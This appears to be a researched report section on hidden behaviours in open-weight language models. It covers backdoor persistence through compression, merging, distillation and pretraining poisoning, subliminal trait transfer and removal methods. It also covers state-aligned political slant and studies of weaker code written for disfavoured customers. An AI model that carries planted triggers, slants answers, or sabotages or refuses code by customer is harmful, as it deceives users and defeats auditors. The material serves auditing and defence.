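Compression usually means storing each weight with less precision. This changes most of the weights slightly, which might blur a hidden behaviour but can also activate one. In 2024 Kazuki Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed that a model can behave normally at full precision and misbehave once a user compresses it. An auditor who tests only the original release could therefore miss a behaviour that appears in the compressed copies many people run.

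Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging. If only one model has a backdoor, averaging dilutes it, so some researchers use merging as a defence. *Lethe* (2025) describes training a benign model on a small set of clean data and merging it into the suspect one. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) point out in *BackFlush* that several such defences need a verified clean model with a compatible architecture. This is a serious obstacle when the originator is the suspect, because the models most compatible with its release are usually derived from that release. Averaging two derivatives that inherited the same planted weights would leave those weights in place.

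Distillation trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher), without copying its weights. If a backdoor's trigger is rare, the developer's questions to the teacher will probably not include it, so the student will see no examples of the planted response. Most backdoors would probably be lost this way. A value tilt should pass on more easily because it affects ordinary answers. Defenders can also use distillation to remove hidden behaviours by training a suspect model on the outputs of a clean one, though they again need a clean model.

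### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher a preference, such as for cats, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named cats more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

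Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with other animals. With the model's default instructions, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

Cloud's team found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from independent ones. A short calculation shows why a shared base helps. Suppose the student starts with weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. For any input, the two models' outputs differ by approximately JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One small training step to reduce the squared error between the outputs moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of that movement and Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be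 negative. So imitating the teacher on any subject, including random numbers, moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them. The calculation doesn't apply if the student starts from unrelated weights.

Later work has shown that this condition is a matter of degree. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials on small models. When teacher and student came from the same 160-million-parameter model, 97% of the students showed the trait more strongly than any student in the control group, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% did so, and their typical gain was below one point. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models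 when the data covers a broad range of subjects, but the effect is most consistent within one family.

The effect may also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually disappeared when they tested the student with different opening instructions from those used in training. Tang and colleagues found the effect when training all the weights, but in a much smaller model.

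The shared base matters for open-weight models because popular families have thousands of derivatives. A company that fine-tunes one Qwen derivative on text written by another meets the shared-base condition without trying. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) warn in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that standard auditing of training data would not catch the signal. An American developer that distils a Chinese model into one it pretrained itself faces a much weaker version of the effect. These experiments mostly concern simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, so they are better evidence about how a slant in values could spread than about a backdoor with a secret trigger.

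### Attempts at removal

If later training does not reliably remove a backdoor by accident, a defender can try to remove it on purpose. This is easiest when the defender knows the trigger and can train the model to ignore it. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) still assumes that the defender knows the trigger. A defender who suspects the model's originator does not know it, so several groups have asked whether removing a known backdoor also removes unknown ones.

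Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether removing one backdoor from a model also suppresses others. They used six models with between one and eight billion parameters, and eight backdoors, which made a model switch to French or German, take a positive or negative tone, write entirely in capitals or in lower case, or repeat one of two fixed sentences. They trained each model to ignore one trigger and then tested the other seven. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either of the letter-case backdoors. The same amount of training on clean text alone had no such effect.

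The main failure was the fixed sentences, which the models still produced almost every time after the researchers had removed any of the other six backdoors. The team found that the more the internal changes from removing one backdoor resembled those needed to remove another, the less of the second backdoor remained. The rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.95 in four of the models, where 1 would be a perfect match. A defender facing an unknown backdoor can't make this comparison, because it requires having already removed that backdoor. All eight triggers also had the same general form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore anything of that form, and an originator could use a different one.

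Another approach is to plant a new backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of removing the unknown one too. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, found that this substantially weakened unknown backdoors in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, provided the defender knew what the attacker wanted the model to do. *Backdoor Collapse* requires no knowledge of the trigger and reports that, after treatment, the planted behaviour appeared in 4.41% of triggered tests on average. Rachapudi and colleagues report about 1% with a method that adds harmless data and then makes the model unlearn it. However, they decide whether a model needs treatment by comparing it with a clean baseline.

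The most relevant result for cases where a model's originator is suspect comes from *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026), published at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Li and Kim first located a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. It depended on the feed-forward layers, the parts of each block that process every token separately, and the model held many redundant copies of it. The backdoor survived until they had undone the planted changes to those layers in at least twelve consecutive blocks, so removing one suspicious component would achieve little.

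In Li and Kim's method, the defender makes several copies of the suspect model, plants a different backdoor in each, and compares each copy with a twin trained only on clean data. Components that change in the same way across all the pairs probably link triggers to behaviours in general. The defender removes or resets those components in the suspect model, then restores its fluency with a little more fine-tuning. Li and Kim tested this on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and on three kinds of behaviour: a slanted tone, refusal to discuss a chosen subject, and insertion of unwanted code. They report that the method consistently eliminated the backdoors and kept the models useful, and they state on their project page that it defeated at least five types of attack.

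A cautious company could apply such a treatment to every model it downloads, but it could not check whether the treatment had worked. These researchers could report success rates because they knew the triggers and could try them again afterwards. A company that does not know the trigger can only observe that its model behaves normally, as it did before the treatment. A later section covers methods that search a model's weights for an unknown trigger.

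### How far the laboratory resembles the real case

Most of these experiments are limited as evidence about states because researchers took a small, finished model, added a backdoor with brief extra training, and then tested for the behaviour they had just planted. Hirundo's modified Qwen model, discussed below with the tests for weaker code, is also an altered copy of a finished release. Accounts of the field sometimes misstate when backdoors were added. *Simulate and Eliminate*, for instance, describes Anthropic's backdoors as planted during pretraining, but Hubinger's team added them by fine-tuning.

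The weakness could distort the results in either direction. A behaviour added at the last moment may be shallow, and so easier to remove through later training than one that developed along with the rest of the model. In that case, the low survival rates above understate the risk. On the other hand, researchers choose behaviours that are easy to plant and count, such as a fixed sentence or a change of language. A state would more likely want a behaviour that adapts to its context, such as adding a subtle flaw suited to whatever program the customer is writing. That may be much harder to plant without damaging the model or revealing the behaviour.

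A few studies have planted backdoors during pretraining. Hu and colleagues pretrained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They used a generous measure, counting the backdoor as successful on a prompt if the model misbehaved at least once in 32 attempts. In their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. With a different kind of trigger, the figures were only 13.1% and 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

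A behaviour learned in pretraining can survive later clean training, but not always, as the German-switching model showed. It seems to last better in larger models. The more successful trigger had a final success rate of 13.1% with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion, which is consistent with what Hubinger's team saw. The experiment also suggests that training a model to take actions requires more poisoned documents than training it to produce gibberish. Even with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the earlier study, the less successful trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run.

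The removal studies include one encouraging result. Gaperon is a family of French and English models whose developers openly built two language-switching backdoors into pretraining so that others could study them. When Bouger and colleagues removed one, the other disappeared as well. But the two backdoors do nearly the same thing, and nobody had designed them to resist removal.

Even the pretraining experiments mostly imitate an outsider poisoning an honest developer's data, so the later training is clean and works against the backdoor to some extent. A dishonest developer would not face that resistance, and could keep retraining until the behaviour survived the kinds of fine-tuning that customers use. The strengthened backdoors in the table come closest to this, but researchers made them by altering finished models. Kimi K2.5 has about 250 times as many parameters as the largest model that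 Hu and colleagues trained. None of these experiments measured how long a behaviour would last in a model of that size if its developer had trained it in throughout, or whether any of the removal methods would affect it.

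## Political slant built into released models

Researchers planted the behaviours in those experiments, but political slant already exists in released models. Several widely used Chinese models answer questions about China in ways that favour its government, mainly because China's published AI rules make companies responsible for keeping politically unwelcome content out of their services. The slant is hardly secret, since anyone can test for it with a list of questions. But a user who reads one answer at a time may still miss it, and a company may inherit it from a model it didn't know it was using.

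### What the tests found

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published test results for three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Its political test consisted of 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. The underlying percentages are fairly low. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that on one set of questions DeepSeek V3.1 went along with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

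In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the developer of Kimi K2.5, which Cursor built on. This time the agency scored models by the average share of party talking points their answers agreed with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, level with the most censored Chinese model the agency had tested, but only 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. The agency had enlarged its question set since September, so these scores can't be compared with the earlier ones.

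CAISI has a political mandate to look for such slant. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models, and CAISI's DeepSeek announcement quotes the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI has not always looked for slant. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has no section on censorship, though the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

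Pan and Xu found the same tendency with a different method in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, February 2026). They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, generally 100 times each. They drew the questions from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were also completely wrong in about 22% of cases, against 6 to 10% for the American models. Most of these models date from 2023, so they are old by the standards of this field.

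Newer figures for Alibaba's Qwen come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Mills (2026), in *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models*, reports that Hirundo found censorship or political bias in 89.8% of one Qwen model's answers on sensitive geopolitical topics. Interpretic AI put Pan and Xu's questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese, and an AI grader marked 98 of the 113 sensitive answers (86.7%) as censored. Interpretic does not name the grading model or say whether a person checked any of the grades. Both companies publish modified versions of Qwen with the slant reduced, and nobody had replicated either result by 1 November, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Hirundo's figure for another model, Qwen3-Coder, was 46.6% on its own 500-question benchmark.

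The German AI company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and rated only 17 to 41% of their answers as balanced, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). The rest repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused.

The percentages for Chinese models range from 5 to about 90 because the testers counted different things. Agreeing with a quarter of the party's talking points is a different failing from refusing a third of questions or giving an unbalanced answer, and each tester chose questions likely to provoke such failings. The slant is consistently in the same direction, but models differ a good deal. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of questions for the testing company Vals AI. When asked whether China violates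 human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and described the violations as extensively documented.

Tests also disagree on whether the slant depends on the language of the prompt. Kimi's slant was nearly four times as strong in Chinese as in English. But *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots, using more than 100 prompts, in which answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* reports a case where Qwen's English answer followed official priorities more closely than its Chinese one. Some of these differences may arise because some tests used chatbots on their makers' websites and others used the bare weights.

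Where a model's slant does differ between languages, language works rather like a trigger, though not a secret one. An auditor who tested Kimi only in English would have missed most of its slant. The language need not be Chinese. StopFake describes an audit in which Policy Genome asked six models from different countries seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek was largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin claims. The test was very small, but few companies would think to run even one of that size.

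### How a slant gets in, and what travels with the weights

Some slant comes from a model's training text. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have kept much information about protests off the Chinese-language internet, while official positions are plentiful there. A model trained on this text will pick up some of its slant, whichever country its developer is in. Researchers studying the influence of China's media identified more than three million relevant Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, according to a Nature paper covered by Fortune (2026). American models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers friendlier to Beijing when asked in Chinese. The research does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies.

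Training text does not seem to fully explain why Chinese models refuse political questions. Pan and Xu found that every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that the gap between Chinese and American models was larger than the gap between languages. If training text were the whole cause, the language of the question should matter more than the developer's nationality. The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predated the government's 2023 rules, also refused the least, although its academic origins may explain that. Pan and Xu suspect that companies deliberately restrict their models to comply with the rules, but they say their study cannot establish the cause.

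A company can build political slant into a model in the later stage of training, when the model learns from examples of good answers. If some examples are refusals to discuss a protest and others dwell on China's achievements, the model learns to do both. China Media Project (2026) concluded that Alibaba had used both kinds of example to train Qwen3, which tended to give positive information about anything related to China.

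Companies that host a model can also add a filter, a separate program that checks the user's question, the search results or the answer as it appears. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) describes a probable example. On 17 November the group asked DeepSeek's chatbot, in Spanish, whether Weibo and other Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. The chatbot found 29 search results, opened five pages and began to summarise them, and then the text vanished. Something outside the model probably removed the text, since the model had already begun to answer.

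A filter of this kind stays on the company's servers, whereas the effects of training are in the weights and so are present in every copy of the model. The distinction matters because people often cite the behaviour of a Chinese chatbot as evidence about the open-weight model of the same name.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, put 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to eight systems, including DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own website and R1 hosted by Amazon. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far each system's answers were from the other systems' answers. The average distance was 0.0561 for DeepSeek's website and 0.0286 for the Amazon version, practically the same as the 0.0285 for the American model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two other AI models scored the answers for evasion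 and censorship on a ten-point scale. DeepSeek's website scored six or seven points above the typical comparison system, and the Amazon version scored no higher than the rest. On 100 questions about sensitive American issues, the two versions of R1 were nearly indistinguishable.

This is hard to reconcile with CAISI's results, which came from DeepSeek weights running without any service filter. The scoring method may explain part of the discrepancy. The judges' overall score is the median across all the questions, so a model could slant 40 of its 100 answers and still score zero. The distance measure uses an average and is more sensitive, but it could easily miss a slant as small as the one in V3.1's English answers. Most plausibly, the service produced most of what users saw on DeepSeek's website, and the weights contained a weaker slant that takes a finer test, or questions in Chinese,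 to detect.

The slant in the weights can then pass to other companies' products. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) found that some Chinese models kept their political slant after Japanese companies retrained them. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, says that developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the official guidance of opinion.

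Evidence on whether distillation passes on political slant is more mixed. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it said that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Arbabi and Kerschbaum, however, trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on a mix of answers from DeepSeek's website and from Claude. The slant was detectable after one pass through the data and grew stronger as DeepSeek's share of the answers increased. Their training answers were about the sensitive topics themselves. A developer distilling a model's skill at mathematics would have few such answers in the data, so the student would have little slant to imitate.

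A company that knows about the slant can reduce it. After Interpretic edited Qwen's weights, the number of censored answers fell from 98 to 4. A known slant is much easier to remove than an unknown backdoor, because the defender can ask the same questions again and count the censored answers. But Mills reports that stripping a Qwen model of its trained restrictions exposed the underlying political bias rather than making the model neutral. The thousands of "abliterated" models online, which have had their refusals removed, may therefore be worse in one respect than the originals, because they may give the official answer to sensitive questions that the originals refused.

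### What a user notices

A user who asks about a banned book and gets an apology knows that the model is withholding something and can look elsewhere. The wrong answers in Pan and Xu's study are harder to spot than such refusals. Some disputed the question, as when one Chinese model replied that there was no official information in China showing that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. Others left out the main point, as in an account of internet management in China that did not mention the system for blocking foreign websites. A few were entirely made up, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

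The invention about Liu is poor propaganda because it takes seconds to disprove. The omission is better suited to influence, since every sentence in such an answer can be true. People who already know about China's internet controls will notice what is missing, but they mostly ask such questions to test the model. People who ask because they don't know are the most likely to believe the answer.

Slant can also appear in answers to ordinary requests. In *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*, underreportedchina reports that Kimi, when asked for programmes that preserve Uyghur culture, recommended an initiative with links to Hong Kong and mainland China. When Estonian intelligence analysts asked DeepSeek about the killings in Bucha, the model acknowledged international concern in vague terms and added, unasked, that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue".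 CEIAS, a Central European research institute, found that the slant extended to questions about other countries, affecting about one in three Kimi answers and one in four DeepSeek answers.

Some models with a political slant produce no text for users. Companies use small "decision models" to decide which requests their main AI system may answer or search for. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports Hirundo's tests of several that developers had built on Alibaba's Qwen. On a 100-point scale of how much a request should be restricted, Perplexity's model rated requests about China 16 points higher than comparable requests about other places. The gap was 15.8 points for Cloudflare's model and 23.1 for a third model, d3. Hirundo sells a remedy for this bias, so these numbers need an independent check. If they hold up, a user of an American product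 could find a harmless question about China blocked and have no reason to suspect that Alibaba's training was involved.

The political slant in Chinese models is well known, but it is often hidden in individual cases. A competent auditor will find it by asking a few hundred questions in several languages. A customer who sees only one answer usually can't detect it, and neither can a customer using a product whose maker hasn't disclosed the underlying model.

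### The missing baseline

Detecting a slant requires a baseline to compare a model's answers with. The original release can serve as the baseline for a tampered copy of a model. Political opinion has no such baseline, because every other model also learned from text that particular people wrote and from particular people's ideas of a good answer.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum deal with this by measuring how a model differs from other models, without claiming which is right. Suppose a perfectly fair answer to some question would score *t* on a scale of slant. The model under test scores *t* + *b*, where *b* is its own slant, and a typical comparison model scores *t* + *c*, where *c* is that model's slant. The difference is *b* − *c*, so the auditor doesn't need to know *t*. But if both models have the same slant, the difference is zero and the comparison doesn't reveal it.

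Most of the comparison models in the audit came from Western companies, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum say that a different set could give different results. An auditor in Beijing who compared Claude with six Chinese models might well calculate, correctly, that Claude was the outlier on Taiwan. On questions about American issues, Arbabi and Kerschbaum's distance measure flagged Claude and Meta's chatbot as unusual. The AI judges did not confirm either finding, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum attribute both to style.

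Slant in favour of a model's owner also occurs outside China. The same audit put 50 questions about Meta to the eight systems. Meta's chatbot gave clearly unusual answers, while a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 4 without the chatbot service did not. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) points to Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose answers maintained that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Neither case involves a state, but both companies evidently could tilt a model towards whoever controls it.

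Models from the United States, France, Canada and Israel gave similar answers about China itself in Arbabi and Kerschbaum's test. This is some evidence that DeepSeek's website is the outlier, but the other models could still be biased. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used a text classifier that was 91% accurate at recognising sanitised Chinese writing, and found evidence of Chinese censorship bias in every model tested. Ozerov's definition of a "pro-China lean" includes describing the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Ozerov is right to state this standpoint openly, but doing so concedes that the scale isn't neutral. Hirundo similarly brands its modified version of Qwen as "Westernized" rather than neutral, in Luria (2026), *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*.

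One way round the problem is to compare a model's responses to similar requests about China and about other places. Hirundo's test of decision models used 496 such pairs, on which an even-handed model would score close to zero. OpenAI's model scored −0.2. Google's scored 5.1, which is well below the Qwen-based models but suggests that some of the effect has nothing to do with Chinese training. The method depends on the paired requests being comparable. Questions about independence for Tibet and for Catalonia have the same form, but there may be good reasons for a model to treat them differently.

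Auditors can check a model's claims about names, dates and documented events against the historical record, which is a better standard for facts than the answers of other models. For example, the claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist is false even if the average model repeats it. This part of a slant is as measurable as any other error. Slant in emphasis and tone is the hardest to measure, and it is also what a state would find easiest to defend.

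### What a covert slant could achieve

Finding a slant in a model does not show that the slant changes anyone's mind. Suppose a popular chatbot quietly argued against its users' views on a tax whenever the subject came up, and that their average opinion moved by one percentage point in two months. Suppose also that a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly would have moved it by twenty points.

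If covert argument were that weak, a state would gain little from giving a popular model a slight political slant. Open argument would work far better, but no developer could build it into a general-purpose model without customers noticing. A one-point shift could still matter in a close referendum if the whole electorate used the same model and the effect lasted, but both conditions are hard to meet, and voters also hear from newspapers, relatives and rival chatbots.

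The tax example assumes that people already have a view for the chatbot to argue against, but much of the slant in Chinese models concerns subjects on which most foreign users have none. Someone who knows nothing about Liu Xiaobo, the status of a disputed reef or the history of a province may take the model's answer as fact. The effect on such users could be much larger than one point, or it could fade within a week because they don't care about the subject. Two months is also short compared with the years a pupil might spend doing homework with the same model.

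A slant can also affect decisions without persuading anyone, when the model itself ranks suppliers, shortlists research papers, or allows and blocks searches. For example, a model that compares ports for a shipping firm could send slightly more of the firm's business to the model's home state without changing the staff's opinions.

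## Tests for weaker code when the prompt names a disfavoured customer

A model that wrote worse software for its home state's opponents could do more lasting harm than one that gave slanted answers to one reader at a time, because a flaw stays in a program for anyone who finds it to exploit. Three security companies have reported something like this in Chinese models. People often cite their studies as signs of a planted behaviour, although none of the companies says it can show intent.

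All three used the same basic design. The tester keeps the programming task fixed and changes only the customer named in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The task doesn't depend on the customer, so an unbiased model should write equally secure code for all of them.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The first study was CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". It sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. It ran DeepSeek-R1's full weights directly, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the results. Another AI model then graded the security of each answer from 1 to 5.

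R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt named no customer, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. CrowdStrike called this relative rise "almost 50%" and wrote in its summary that sensitive topics raise the likelihood of severe flaws "by up to 50%". VentureBeat's headline, *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*, omits the "up to", and "injects" makes the flaws sound deliberate.

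Even 8.2 points may overstate the effect of mentioning Tibet, because the prompt also added an industrial control system. A fairer comparison is with a prompt that mentions a control system but no particular place. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* covers earlier figures that CrowdStrike gave the Washington Post in September 2025. In those figures, 22.8% of answers about industrial control systems had flaws, rising to 42.1% when the customer was Islamic State. If the two sets of figures are comparable, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 points.

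The Islamic State figure weakens the case for sabotage, because many governments besides Beijing oppose that group and developers everywhere train their models to treat it as dangerous. R1 seems to write worse code for customers it has been trained to treat as bad, and a Chinese developer's idea of a bad customer includes some that most other countries accept.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, in 45% of cases. Its reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the program, but its answer was a one-line apology. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" because it must come from the model's weights. Training produced this conditional behaviour, but it is hardly hidden, because the customer sees the refusal.

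In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community centre. R1 built working pages for signing up and managing users, but the site didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws, while similar requests for a football fan club's website produced milder ones.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow the party line, and that R1 came to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics. The model would then behave worse in general when those words appear in a prompt, and write careless code when the task is programming. The idea comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code began to behave badly on unrelated subjects. CrowdStrike proposes a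 similar effect in the other direction, from politics to code, but lacked the information to test this.

In an independent attempt to reproduce the effect, described in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz ran two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and found no noticeable difference. This is weak evidence against the effect. R1's code was vulnerable about 85% of the time even without a trigger, which left little room for it to get worse, and 100 programs per condition are too few to detect a change of eight percentage points. A second test used 282 samples from a public benchmark and a conventional code scanner, and also found no effect. According to the post, CrowdStrike left out many details of its design, and the team that ran these tests had no security background.

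The difference between 19% and 85% is more troubling than the failed replication, because both teams used an AI judge to measure how often the same model writes vulnerable code, although on different tasks. CrowdStrike checked its judge against a human on 85 answers and found it 91% accurate. That is good enough to rank models, but the 9% error rate is about as large as the effect CrowdStrike reported. Random errors would only make that effect harder to detect, but a judge that marked code down for mentioning Tibet could create a false effect. CrowdStrike does not say whether it hid the customer's name from the judge.

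### Booz Allen's five models

In May 2026 the American defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton ran a broader test, published as *What's in America's Code?* (2026). It compared four Chinese models with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt said that the code was for a US government agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 also rose, one by 20% and the other by 5%. Claude's score fell by 18%.

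Kimi K2.5 was the only Chinese model whose score did not change, and Booz Allen says it performed best overall. It still refused politically sensitive requests and cited Chinese law in its reasoning, so a model can have political training without writing weaker code for disfavoured customers.

The 130% is a change in a composite score, so it isn't directly comparable with CrowdStrike's percentages. It also comes without an error range or a count of the programs behind it. Booz Allen's main report mentions "more than 2,800 trials", but its technical appendix gives a total of 3,389 test runs and says it could score only 1,016 of them (30%) "due to refusals". Spread evenly, those would amount to about 200 programs for each model, with seven or eight of the 200 for each of the 27 versions of the prompt.

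Refusals don't seem to fully explain why 70% of all runs went unscored. On tasks designed to provoke refusals, the five models' average refusal rates range from 2% to 80%, with a mean of about 35%. Language may explain some of the remaining unscored runs, since half of the prompt configurations were in Mandarin and Booz Allen bases its findings on the English ones.

Missing runs can also distort a comparison. If a model refuses the harder tasks for one customer but attempts them for another, the two sets of programs will differ in difficulty. Average code quality can then differ between the sets even if the model writes equally good code for both customers on the tasks it attempts for both.

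The claims about refusals also have problems. Booz Allen gave the models mock US government tasks directed against China, and matching tasks directed against Russia. It writes in the appendix that every Chinese vendor did the Russian version and refused the Chinese one "in all cases", and that this held across "all five vendors", although only four of the five were Chinese. Its own chart contradicts this. According to Simis' *What's in America's Code?*, a short summary of the study, the chart shows refusal rates of 8% to 80% for the Chinese models. Booz Allen also writes in the appendix that each task has two versions, but it lists eleven tasks about China and nine about Russia, with no Russian counterpart for a whistleblower app and a messaging app for Uyghurs. The chart supports the weaker claim that Chinese models refuse some tasks Beijing would dislike, at rates that vary widely between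 models.

Booz Allen says it saw no model insert a backdoor and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. It still recommends banning such models from government use. It also advertises its investment in tools for testing foreign models, and demand for this testing would rise if readers took the warning seriously.

### Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder

Hirundo published the most careful of the three studies in October 2026. As Luria describes, the company repeatedly asked a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder to build the same small web service, where users could sign up, log in and store a private secret. The model built 190 apps for each of three named customers (a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group) and another 380 for neutral customers.

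Hirundo tested the code with BaxBench rather than an AI judge. BaxBench is a public benchmark that runs each app and attacks it with ready-made exploits, and Hirundo counted an app as hackable if at least one attack succeeded. This is a much better measure than a grade from 1 to 5, because a successful attack leaves little doubt that the app is vulnerable.

Attacks succeeded against 70% of the apps for the US contractor and 59% of those for the Chinese one, a gap of 11 percentage points. Hirundo advertised the relative increase, 19% (11 divided by 59), and Arghire (2026) repeated that figure in the SecurityWeek article *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*.

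A gap between two samples always carries some uncertainty. If all 190 apps count in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 190 + 0.59 × 0.41 / 190) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 points. An approximate 95% interval is 1.96 times that on either side of 11, which gives 1 to 21 points. So the data fit a trivial difference about as well as one twice the size of the headline figure.

The denominators may be smaller than 190, because the model built that many apps but Hirundo attacked only those that ran. If fewer than about 144 in each group ran, the same calculation would give an interval that includes zero. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that Hirundo's own statistical tests found chance to be an unlikely explanation, so probably only a modest number of apps failed to run. Still, the interval of 1 to 21 is a best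 case because it assumes that every app ran.

Hirundo reported two other gaps. Nearly half of the apps for the Hong Kong group let any logged-in user read everyone else's secrets, against about a third for neutral customers. When the prompt also asked for secure code, 74% of the US contractor's apps were hackable, against 59% for neutral customers, but the contractor's figure comes from only 70 apps. If that gap is real, asking for secure code doesn't remove it.

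The choice of task matters more than any of these intervals. Hirundo first tried 11 tasks on a small scale and picked the one with the clearest gap. Some of the 11 would show a gap by chance even if the model treated every customer alike, and picking the clearest gap favours those tasks. Running the chosen task many more times is a fair check if the final count excludes the first runs. But the result describes only that task, and the gap on a typical task is probably smaller.

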